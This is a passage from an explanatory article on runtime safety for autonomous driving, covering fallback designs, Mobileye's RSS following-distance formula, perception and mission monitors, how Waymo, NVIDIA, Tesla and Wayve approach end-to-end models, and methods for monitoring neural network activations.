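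Designers can give a car several fallbacks to try in order. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the car first continues along its last accepted path, which is enough for a brief fault. If that path is no longer safe, the car follows a separately planned fail-safe path, and if that fails too, it makes an emergency stop. The system does not check the emergency stop, because it has no further fallback. The design avoided collisions in simulated scenarios even when a component issued unsafe commands. However, stopping is not safe everywhere, because a stationary car on a motorway is itself an obstacle.

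*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes an alternative to switching, in which filters adjust the main controller's command gradually and only as far as safety requires. This avoids an abrupt change, but the car then follows a learned command combined with a correction, so engineers can no longer test the fallback as a separate manoeuvre.

### A rule for following distance

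Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, call their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense principles into mathematics, among them not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. The rule for a car following another in the same lane gives a minimum gap:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) ]₊

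The symbols have these meanings:

- d_min is the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a_max,accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- a_min,brake is the least it will brake afterwards.
- a_max,brake is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.
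- [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. Then

d_min = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

The rear car could need 65.4 metres to stop, while the front car could stop in 25, so the minimum safe gap, d_min, is 40.4 metres. If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may take up to the response time to react. It must then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is already stationary, it must not set off.

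The rule therefore also sets when normal driving can resume. With a gap of 36 metres, the rear car needs to slow only to about 19.2 m/s before the gap is long enough, if the front car keeps its speed. Designers may add a margin so that control does not switch back and forth around the threshold.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds in this way never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. Each pair of cars yields a limit on acceleration, and the car can obey all these limits by applying the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

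The proof's value depends on the chosen numbers. In the example, the safe gap would be 45.4 metres if the front car could brake at 10 m/s², and 65.4 metres if the rule allowed for an instant stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps based on an instant stop would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the choice determines which risks other drivers have to accept.

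The calculation also depends on the perception system's output. The table shows how different errors in that output would affect the example if the front car then braked as hard as the rule accounts for.

| Error in perception | What the rule does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| True gap 36 m, reported as 41 m | Finds the gap safe | Collision at up to 5.9 m/s (21 km/h) |
| Gap 41 m, front car at 18 m/s reported as 20 m/s | Requires 40.4 m instead of 45.1 m | Collision at up to 5.7 m/s (21 km/h) |
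| True gap 41 m, reported as 36 m | Requires braking | Unnecessary slowing |
| Front car not detected | Has no pair of cars to evaluate | No protection from the rule |

A perception error of a few metres therefore weakens the guarantee, and failing to detect a car removes it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that perception is easier to validate than driving decisions, because testers can compare recorded sensor data with the ground truth. They estimate that, with separate sensor systems, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate perception.

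### Checking perception on board and from a control room

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, April 2026), from Clausthal University of Technology, applies the check to perception instead of the path. The design runs several learned perception models side by side, each with its own object list. A Function Monitor draws a zone around the car based on its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It compares the lists only inside this zone, because harmless differences over distant objects would constantly trigger alarms. If the lists differ on an object's class, distance or size by more than the thresholds from a hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag. A voter then excludes the model that deviates from the majority.

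All the models could still be wrong about something that their training data did not include. An Anomaly Monitor, itself a neural network, therefore checks for images unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is meant to switch to a second perception path that uses no machine learning. This path groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by shape and size, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A flag from either monitor also starts a recording, which developers can use for retraining.

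When the car cannot resolve a problem, an operator at a remote command centre receives its camera and lidar data and takes over responsibility for the vehicle. The operator can change its driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive it remotely or send someone to the scene. The car takes back control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with one camera model and one lidar model. In one test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the vehicle's path. The camera model labelled the box a truck and the lidar model found no vehicle, so the ID.3 made an emergency stop once the box entered the zone. Two models that disagree cannot form a majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not determine which model was right.

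In another test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor did not flag the scene. This shows that detecting an anomaly and retraining on it can work, but the second test repeated a scene the model had just been trained on. The study gives no rates of missed anomalies or false alarms.

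The researchers have not yet tested the switch to the non-learned path. A person lying on the ground would be a good test, because a rule based on upright cylinders might not classify them as a pedestrian. The design also requires every perception model to deliver an object list, so it does not suit a model that outputs only a path.

### Checking the rest of the journey

A car can drive without any danger of collision and still do the wrong thing. It might skip a required stop, enter a closed area or take a detour that its remaining energy does not allow. In June 2026, Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extended the checker to such cases. They define a mission by its checkpoints, goal, restricted regions and remaining budget. Their monitor predicts what a command would lead to over the next H steps and accepts the command only if

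(x̂_t+k, ẑ_t+k) ∈ S_p ∩ S_m for every k from 1 to H

Here x̂ is the predicted state of the vehicle, ẑ is its predicted progress on the mission and t is the current step. S_p is the set of states with enough distance to other vehicles, enough time to collision and enough room at the edge of the road. S_m is the set of states from which the car can still complete the mission. If any predicted step falls outside either set, the car stays in its lane and slows down instead.

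Tsai and Hariri injected faults into the commands of a rule-based planner in a simplified highway simulator and ran 108 trials per method. Without a checker, the car completed 44% of its missions. A Simplex checker that tested only driving safety also reached 44% and detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that checked mission rules against the current state detected faults in 41% of trials but did not raise the success rate, because it often reacted too late. The predictive monitor detected faults in 59% of trials and raised the success rate to 73%. It also cut the share of trials in which the car entered a restricted region from 31% to 15%.

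The zero for the Simplex checker follows from the test's design, which gave that checker no information about checkpoints or closed areas. The result shows that a checker enforces only the rules it contains, not that Simplex is a poor architecture. In a smaller experiment that addresses more directly whether the driver can stay opaque, Tsai and Hariri replaced the planner with a ready-made neural network without retraining it. Over 36 trials, success rose from 28% without a checker to 75% with the predictive monitor, about the same as with the rule-based planner.

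The car completed 52% of missions with a look-ahead horizon of one step and 72% with four steps. Longer horizons barely changed the figure. In trials without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on the horizon. Mission success rates in those trials differ by multiples of one sixth, which suggests only a few runs per setting.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 trials with the predictive monitor in which the mission failed. The fallback had started in all of them, and 24 included a breach of driving safety. Detection was late or absent in only nine, so a better detector alone would not have prevented most of these failures. Staying in the lane and slowing down was evidently not safe in every situation, particularly in dense traffic.

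### Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye

Companies have adopted parts of this approach for learned drivers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists safety filters among the structures that many recent end-to-end systems retain, but counts runtime safety assurance as an open challenge.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the company's validation layer as a separate "AI-based safety system" that monitors every path the driving software proposes. The layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls this arrangement non-negotiable but does not say how often the layer intervenes, how often it is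 wrong or what the car does after a rejection.

Waymo's layer differs from Simplex because it is AI-based, whereas engineers can completely verify the simple part of Simplex. Limits and laws may be exact, but a learned checker needs its own statistical evidence. Waymo's case for the layer therefore depends on the checker having an easier task than the driver and on the two not failing in the same situations.

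NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, according to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows an end-to-end model alongside a conventional modular system. The car follows the end-to-end model's plan if that plan passes the safety guardrails, and otherwise follows the modular system's plan. An NVIDIA text republished by Self Driving Cars 360 describes the guardrails as deterministic and rule-based. The Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end system with a classical safety system in this way, according to a daily.dev summary of an NVIDIA post. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, says such safeguards are needed because systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Using a complete second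 driver as the fallback lets the car continue its journey when a plan is rejected, but the company then has to develop and validate two drivers.

Mobileye starts from majority voting. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* illustrates the benefit with three sensors that missed none, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. If the car brakes whenever at least two sensors detect someone, and the sensors fail independently, the chance of a miss is about 1.1 in 100,000. Developers testing the whole system as a black box would need around 100,000 successful stops to show the same, which is 100 times as many encounters.

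Voting suits a choice between braking and not braking, but three systems may give three different answers about where a lane runs. For such cases Mobileye uses a Primary system that proposes an answer, a Guardian that judges whether it is valid and a Fallback whose answer the car uses if the Guardian rejects the Primary's. Slides from Mobileye state that if each system fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². The reason is that a wrong result requires two failures. Either the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, or the Fallback is wrong and the car uses it because the Primary or the Guardian failed. If all three fail with probability ε, these cases add up to

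3ε² − 2ε³

which is about three in a million for ε = 0.001. If the systems tend to fail together, the true figure can be much higher.

The simpler rule of braking whenever any sensor signals for it would miss fewer obstacles but roughly triple unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, which reported on a January 2025 talk. For driving decisions, Mobileye relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which has the car allow for the worst behavior the rule assumes of people instead of predicting what they will do.

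### Safety against progress

A checker can prevent collisions by making the car stop too often. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a rule-based fallback layer over a learned planner cut simulated collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but overly passive driving increased by 29.5%. *The Safety Shell* (2023) explains that comparing several perception systems can also stop the car unnecessarily, because insignificant differences between them can trigger the fallback.

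*AutoAgent0* (2026) measured this trade-off by adding parts one at a time to a learned driver called SparseDriveV2. The tests simulated unusual and dangerous situations.

| Configuration | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rule-based check and cautious fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better detection as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
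| With alternative manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The rule-based check removed almost four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car had no alternative after a rejection. Better detection improved both figures by finding missed road users and removing false detections. In the full system, a vision-language model chooses manoeuvres such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and each one must pass the same check. More routes then succeeded, but collisions rose again because moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. The model also takes seconds to choose, which suits a stopped car better than one facing a sudden hazard.

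In a separate comparison on 160 routes, adding only braking based on RSS lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. These routes contain far more hazards than ordinary driving, so the figures show the direction of the trade-off but not its size in everyday traffic.

### Missing rules and hidden causes

Some situations have no agreed rule. Mobileye points out that two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead but may disagree on whether to give way to it. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest speed would be a crawl because a child could run out, but people drive faster than that. A rule has to set how much risk is reasonable, and Mobileye wants regulators to decide. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end models, argues more broadly that written rules are brittle.

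If the checker lacks a rule for a situation, the learned driver still handles it, so the car need not be more dangerous than it would be without a checker. A rule that forbids the right action does more harm. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane and the checker rejects every path across a solid line, the car stays where it is. A remote operator, as in the Connected Dependability Cage, can resolve this, but the company then needs enough operators for the whole fleet.

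Rejections also tell developers little about why the learned driver failed. Suppose the checker rejects a path that runs through a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The log can contain the path, the pedestrian's position and the rule that the path broke, but developers cannot tell from these whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault. A driver that deteriorates but stays within the checker's limits causes no rejections. A good checker can even hide a driver's poor performance before release, so developers also need to test the driver with the checker switched off, as *SafetyNet* did.

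Supporters of checkers can answer that rejections are useful measurements even when their cause is unknown. Engineers can count them by road type, weather and software version, and an increase after an update gives them a reason to investigate. The recordings in the Connected Dependability Cage supply examples for retraining. Waymo also uses a separate AI system, the Critic, to review driving on the road and in simulation. It looks for poor behaviour that a hard limit would allow, such as uncomfortable braking. Engineers still need intermediate results to trace that behaviour to its source, and Waymo's design provides them alongside the checker.

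## The case for one end-to-end model judged by how it drives

To use an object list or a checker, engineers must decide in advance what matters on the road, by choosing what to list or which paths to forbid. Tesla and Wayve argue that people cannot do this well enough for everyday traffic. Both companies train one network on a great deal of driving and judge it mainly by how the car behaves.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the company's design at a research workshop in October 2025. The network takes in camera video, the route and the car's speed, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands (Elluswamy, 2025, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*). Tesla used to have separate modules, which Elluswamy grants were "so much easier to debug", but the company gave them up because it concluded that they limited how well the car could drive.

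### Judgements that are hard to write as rules

One of Elluswamy's examples is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go round it in the oncoming lane. A conventional planner would give each option a penalty and choose the option with the lower one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 5 for driving through the puddle and 20 for entering the oncoming lane. The car then drives through every puddle, however deep. If engineers cut the lane penalty to 4, the car goes round every puddle, even just before a blind bend. They could add terms for how far the car can see, the puddle's depth and the car's speed, but each new term needs a weight that suits every other situation too.

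Braking raises the same difficulty, because there is no single correct moment to start. Braking early makes the car slow, braking late makes it uncomfortable, and the right balance depends on speed. In another of Elluswamy's clips, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross, although there is no risk of collision. In a third, the car reverses and drives round geese that are standing still on the road. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he joked that a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" to tell the two cases apart.

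Tesla therefore trains the network on human driving, so that it learns these trade-offs from what people did. The clips show that the network can make such judgements, but Tesla selected the clips, so they do not show how often it judges correctly. Tesla must also still decide what good driving is. Elluswamy says that some people drive dangerously, so Tesla has to select which driving to copy, and it also penalises collisions in simulation. The value judgements move from the planner's code to the training data and the penalties, where an outsider may find them harder to examine.

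### What modules lose, and what joint training optimises

Elluswamy's second argument is that the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined". Suppose a detector estimates a 40% chance that a dark shape at the kerb is a person. If the interface passes on only objects above 50%, the planner receives nothing and the car keeps its speed. A planner that received the 40% estimate could slow down a little. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) had already listed this loss of uncertainty as a drawback of modular systems, and added that later modules cannot recover information the interface leaves out. Engineers can pass probabilities between modules, but Elluswamy doubts this works well in practice.

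Training the whole network at once also changes which errors it learns to avoid. Engineers who train a detector separately might penalise every misplaced box equally. In joint training, the penalty comes from the path. Let θ be one weight in the perception layers, z a number that those layers pass on, p the planned path and L the path's error, such as its distance from the path a human driver took. The effect of the weight on the error is

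∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂p × ∂p/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

This quantity is a gradient, and it determines how far and in which direction training changes the weight. The middle factor measures how much the path depends on z. If z is the position of a parked car across the street, a half-metre error hardly alters the path, so the factor is near zero and training does little to correct the error. The same error in the position of a pedestrian at the kerb can alter the path a great deal, so training corrects it. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that gradients "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

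In the comparison by Weng and colleagues, the planner's path error was about half as large with embeddings as with decoded boxes, which supports the claim about lost information. However, joint training does little to make the network represent anything that never affected a recorded path. A safety engineer may still want to know whether the network can detect a person standing well back from the road.

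It can also teach the network to react to the wrong thing. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video from all the cameras amounts to roughly two billion tokens, or units of input, from which the network must produce two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, the network could learn to brake when branches move if braking and moving branches often coincided in the training data. Tesla addresses this by collecting many rare situations from customers' cars, so that such accidental patterns stop predicting the right answer.

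### When written safety logic runs out

Wayve applies the argument to safety rules. Its engineers told Reuters in July 2026 that rules for very unusual situations are hard to write (Shirouzu, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*). Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, said that a pre-programmed system's safety logic "becomes brittle" in such situations, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. Chief executive Alex Kendall also rejects combining a learned driver with hard constraints. In a November 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that such hybrids often combine the worst of both approaches or add cost and complexity.

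A clip from Tesla shows how a learned driver can react to a hazard that a simple rule would miss. A car ahead on a highway starts to spin and moves away from the Tesla's path. The Tesla brakes at about 4 m/s² before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back into its lane. A rule that extended the other car's motion in a straight line would have found no conflict when the Tesla began braking.

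This is a good argument for a learned driver but a weaker one against a checker, which would not have stopped the Tesla from braking early. The puddle supports Wayve's case better, because a rule against entering the oncoming lane would block the right action there. The harm such rules do depends on how often they block a safe path compared with a dangerous one, and neither company's public statements give those figures.

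### What the companies offer in place of inspectable parts

Tesla's main substitute for testing parts is a second network that simulates the road. Given past video and a steering or pedal command, it generates what all eight cameras would record next. Engineers connect it to the driving network to run closed-loop tests and replay old failures. In one case, earlier software passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. In the replay, a newer version gives the person more room. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene so that another car cuts in. The University of Cambridge describes similar tests at Wayve, which generates near collisions and unpredictable pedestrians. Tesla's Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest problem in self-driving, and Wayve's Kendall lists measurement among the areas where research still has the most to gain. Elluswamy's talks include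 clips of the simulator but no figures for how often its results match what happens on the road.

Tesla also evaluates its software across the fleet. Small networks in customers' cars detect particular situations, and the system compares what the driving model predicted with what happened. Engineers use the results to build a balanced test set, because a random sample would be mostly uneventful highway driving. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the February one, Elluswamy (2026) said that 1.3 million vehicles had Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. He said that, over more than 10 billion miles, driving with it was twice as safe as driving manually with Tesla's active safety features.

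That is far more driving than any test programme could cover, but a person was ready to intervene during most of it, so the figure measures the software and its supervisor together. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on, so the two sets of miles may differ in difficulty, although Tesla reports an advantage both on and off the highway. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop and deploy but told Shirouzu, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." His university works with Wayve on DriveSafeAI, a project that is to publish validation methods for regulators, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

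### Readable outputs on request

Besides driving commands, Tesla's network can output objects, traffic lights, road boundaries or a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene when engineers prompt it. Engineers can also ask it in plain language why it made a decision. If a car parks too close to another, they can check whether the reconstruction put the other car in the wrong place. Elluswamy compares these outputs to reasoning traces, the written steps a language model produces before its answer, and says they help provide safety guarantees.

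But the car doesn't need these outputs to drive. In February, Elluswamy explained that developers can attach them during training and detach them on the road, where producing them all would take too long. An output that engineers request after an incident can help them find the cause, but a runtime monitor can't use it unless the car also computes it while driving. Kendall suggests that regulators could question Wayve's model in ordinary language, but as of November 2025 the company's demonstrations of this ran outside the car. He expected Wayve's next generation of onboard computers to be powerful enough to do this in the car.

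A model's explanation may have little to do with the path it plans. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave research models different explanations for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the models had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* found that removing written reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that *More Than Meets the Eye?* compares models trained with and without reasoning, so it cannot show whether a finished model depends on what it writes. The objection does not apply to *CausalDriveBench*, which changes the explanation given to the same model. None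 of these results come from Tesla's or Wayve's own models, and geometric outputs may be more closely tied to the path than text is. But the results mean that a company offering explanations as oversight should show that changing the explanation changes the driving.

### Wayve's safety map

Wayve's driving model also produces what Shirouzu describes as a safety map of the traffic situation, and identifies safe paths for the car. That description does not make clear whether the same network produces the map and the path, or whether the car has to stay within the map. If the same layers produce both, the map will omit any pedestrian those layers miss, and the path will not account for that pedestrian either. If Wayve can test the map separately and the car must stay within it, the map would work much like the guardrails in GM's design.

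Other signs suggest that Wayve does not rely on one undivided network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points to a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram, but its author found no details of how it works. Kendall himself says that more data alone will not remove a model's errors and that the architecture has to be functionally safe.

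Outsiders who have tried the system praise its driving but want more insight into it. Nissan plans to use it in a van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into". In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, the engineering consultant Dickmann (2025) describes riding through German towns in one of Wayve's cars and finding it smooth and suitably cautious. He still expects the hardest questions for end-to-end systems to be about safety cases and the explanations needed for European approval. IoT Insider reported in September 2026 that when Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London, a trained driver stayed in each car to supervise.

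### How far apart the designs are

Waymo makes the strongest public objection to end-to-end models. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, as saying that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He argued that even the largest models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot undo a mistake by starting again. Waymo has tried such systems itself, which gives its judgement weight, but it supplied no test results to support the claim. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

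The word "pure" matters here because "end-to-end" has more than one definition. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that it describes training in which gradients pass through the whole network, and that a network trained this way can still have modules. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) likewise separates monolithic end-to-end models, which have no intermediate tasks, from modular ones. Others use the term only for the monolithic kind. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), for example, defines it as a single learned module that replaces all the others. By Anguelov's definition, Waymo's model is also end-to-end, since its parts train together. Waymo itself says that the many specialised modules of its early years became "modular spaghetti" that it could not maintain.

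| Company | Trained as a whole | Readable outputs | Check on the path in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Yes | On request; the car can drive without them | Two computers compare copies of the networks |
| Wayve | Yes | Safety map; explanations in language | Safety subsystem, details not public |
| Waymo | Yes | Objects and maps | Separate validation layer |

Tesla's two computers protect against hardware failure but not against mistakes in the network itself.

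Much of the disagreement is therefore about degree. The remaining dispute is whether a driving system needs at least one fixed interface that engineers can test independently, with outputs whose meaning stays the same when they retrain the model. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single undivided model is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. The article adds that a company must also be able to prove that its system is safe, which is easier when engineers can test modules separately. For example, engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the sensor fusion encoder finds them all. Elluswamy calls the boundaries between modules "artificial bottlenecks" that limit how well the car can drive.

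Tesla could check its prompted outputs in the same way and calculate how many pedestrians they miss. That count would be weaker evidence of how the car behaves, because the path does not have to agree with those outputs. A checker that compares every path with the list of objects would catch some of the mismatches, and it needs a fixed format only for objects and paths. A company could then keep the driving network in one piece and still give engineers an interface to test. Tesla and Wayve would have to accept that the checker will sometimes reject a manoeuvre that a good human driver would make.

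## What runtime monitors can detect, and whether they need to see inside the network

A checker can compare a path with a list of objects, but it cannot detect from the list alone that an object is missing. Runtime monitors check for signs of such errors. Some read only the network's input and output, while others also read its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

A September 2026 audit of two driving models found no measurable benefit from adding activations to a good monitor of the vehicle's state and the model's output. Many researchers have expected activations to give better warning, because they contain information that the output leaves out. Experiments on other models and other kinds of failure are more favourable to activations.

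### Conditions, inputs and errors

In April 2026, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divided monitors by what they look for:

- A design-domain monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, usually with written rules about quantities such as speed, position or rainfall.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. It reads only the input and other sensor data.
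- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular network is wrong, using its activations or its output.

A design-domain monitor should raise the alarm if heavy snow falls on a car designed for dry roads. An out-of-distribution monitor should flag the case described earlier in which the car missed a pedestrian in an inflatable costume, and an out-of-model-scope monitor should flag the one in which it missed a pedestrian in an ordinary coat.

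Many published "out-of-distribution detectors" read a network's activations, and researchers often score them on how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. They therefore want researchers to score such monitors on the network errors the detectors catch.

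### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. If x is the image, E the part that compresses it and D the part that rebuilds it, the reconstruction error is

e(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

which adds up the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary street scenes should rebuild them well and do worse on anything unusual. Engineers choose a threshold, for instance the error that 99% of ordinary images stay below, and the monitor flags every image above it.

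This method needs only the camera image, so it works with any driving network, including one that outputs only a path. However, Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder can therefore rebuild a scene well even when the driving network misreads it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested two versions of SelfOracle, a monitor of this type, on 15 unsafe plans from a driving model that states its reasoning in words. One version flagged one plan and the other flagged two.

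### Boxes, patterns and densities

Other monitors record the activations that the network produces on its training data and flag later activations that differ from them. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one such method, by Henzinger and colleagues, that stores the range of each neuron's activations in a hidden layer.

| Training image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
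| B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Range | 0.2–0.6 | 1.1–1.8 | 0.0–0.3 |

The three ranges form a box. A new image with activations (0.5, 1.4, 0.2) falls inside it, so the monitor accepts the output. An image with activations (0.5, 1.4, 0.9) falls outside because the third neuron's value is too high, so the monitor flags it. The box also contains (0.6, 1.8, 0.3), which combines the highest values of all three neurons, even though no training image produced those values together.

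Engineers can exclude such corners by grouping similar images and drawing a smaller box around each group. If A and C share one box and B has its own, the corner lies outside both boxes, as does the point (0.5, 1.4, 0.2), which seemed unremarkable before. Tighter boxes catch more odd inputs but also reject more good ones.

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) stores less information. For each training image that the network classified correctly, it records only whether each neuron in layers close to the output is on (above zero) or off. Image A gives the pattern on-on-off, while B and C give on-on-on. A new pattern, off-on-on, differs from the nearest stored pattern, on-on-on, in one neuron. The monitor flags it if engineers require an exact match and accepts it if they allow one difference.

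A density model estimates how common a set of activations is. A Gaussian mixture, for example, describes the training activations as K overlapping clusters:

p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here z is the list of activations, πₖ is the share of the data in cluster k, and N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μₖ and spread Σₖ. The monitor's score is −log p(z), which rises as the activations become rarer. With a single cluster and independent neurons, the score equals a constant plus

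½ Σᵢ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron i. A neuron two standard deviations from its mean adds 2 to the score. If all three neurons are that far out they add 6, compared with an average of 1.5 for ordinary inputs. A density model can therefore flag a corner that a box accepts.

All these methods need the training data and the network's activations while the car drives. End-to-end models and separate perception networks both have activations, so the methods can be used however developers divide the system into modules. Whether a company can use them depends on who controls the network. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, explain that companies often buy learned components from third parties and get neither the weights nor the training data.

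Engineers must also choose which layer to monitor. Early layers carry details of the raw data, and later ones more of the network's interpretation. Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods did best on different datasets, with no agreed guidance on which to use. In a benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods that had done well in their original papers performed poorly.

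### Disagreement between runs or networks

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask for the same answer several times. Dropout is a technique that switches off random neurons, normally only during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers leave it on and run the network T times on the same image. If run t gives probability pₜ that an object is a pedestrian, the mean and spread are

p̄ = (1/T) Σ pₜ and σ² = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − p̄)²

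Three runs that give 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Three runs that give 0.95, 0.40 and 0.75 have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.23, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on which neurons happened to be active.

An ensemble uses several separately trained networks instead. The monitor then needs only their outputs, but the outputs have to be comparable. Object lists can be matched entry by entry, but paths are harder to compare because one network might pass a puddle on the left while another drives slowly through it, and both could be right. Either method multiplies the computing time, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

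### Predictors trained on failures

Unusual activations are only indirect evidence of an error. A supervised predictor instead learns from cases in which the network went wrong. Engineers run the network on recorded or simulated drives, label each frame as a success or a failure, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. In its simplest form, the classifier computes a risk

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·u + b))

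where u is a list of features and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The features can be activations, outputs, the vehicle's speed or anything else the monitor can read. Sharifi and colleagues used outputs and driving conditions. Their monitor forecasts how far the vehicle will stray from the middle of its lane over the next three seconds, and raises an alarm if a pessimistic forecast crosses the limit.

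| Method | What the monitor reads | What the architecture must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Design-domain rules | Vehicle and weather sensors | Measurable limits on operating conditions |
| Reconstruction error | Camera images | Access to raw images |
| Boxes, patterns, densities | Activations | Access to a layer and to training data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Outputs of repeated runs | Control over the network and spare computing power |
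| Ensemble | Outputs of several networks | Outputs in a comparable form |
| Failure predictor | Any of these | Labelled failures of the network in use |

A failure predictor can take any features as input, so researchers can measure what activations contribute by changing only the monitor's inputs while keeping the classifier and the failures fixed.

### The audit of September 2026

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ran this comparison on two models. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

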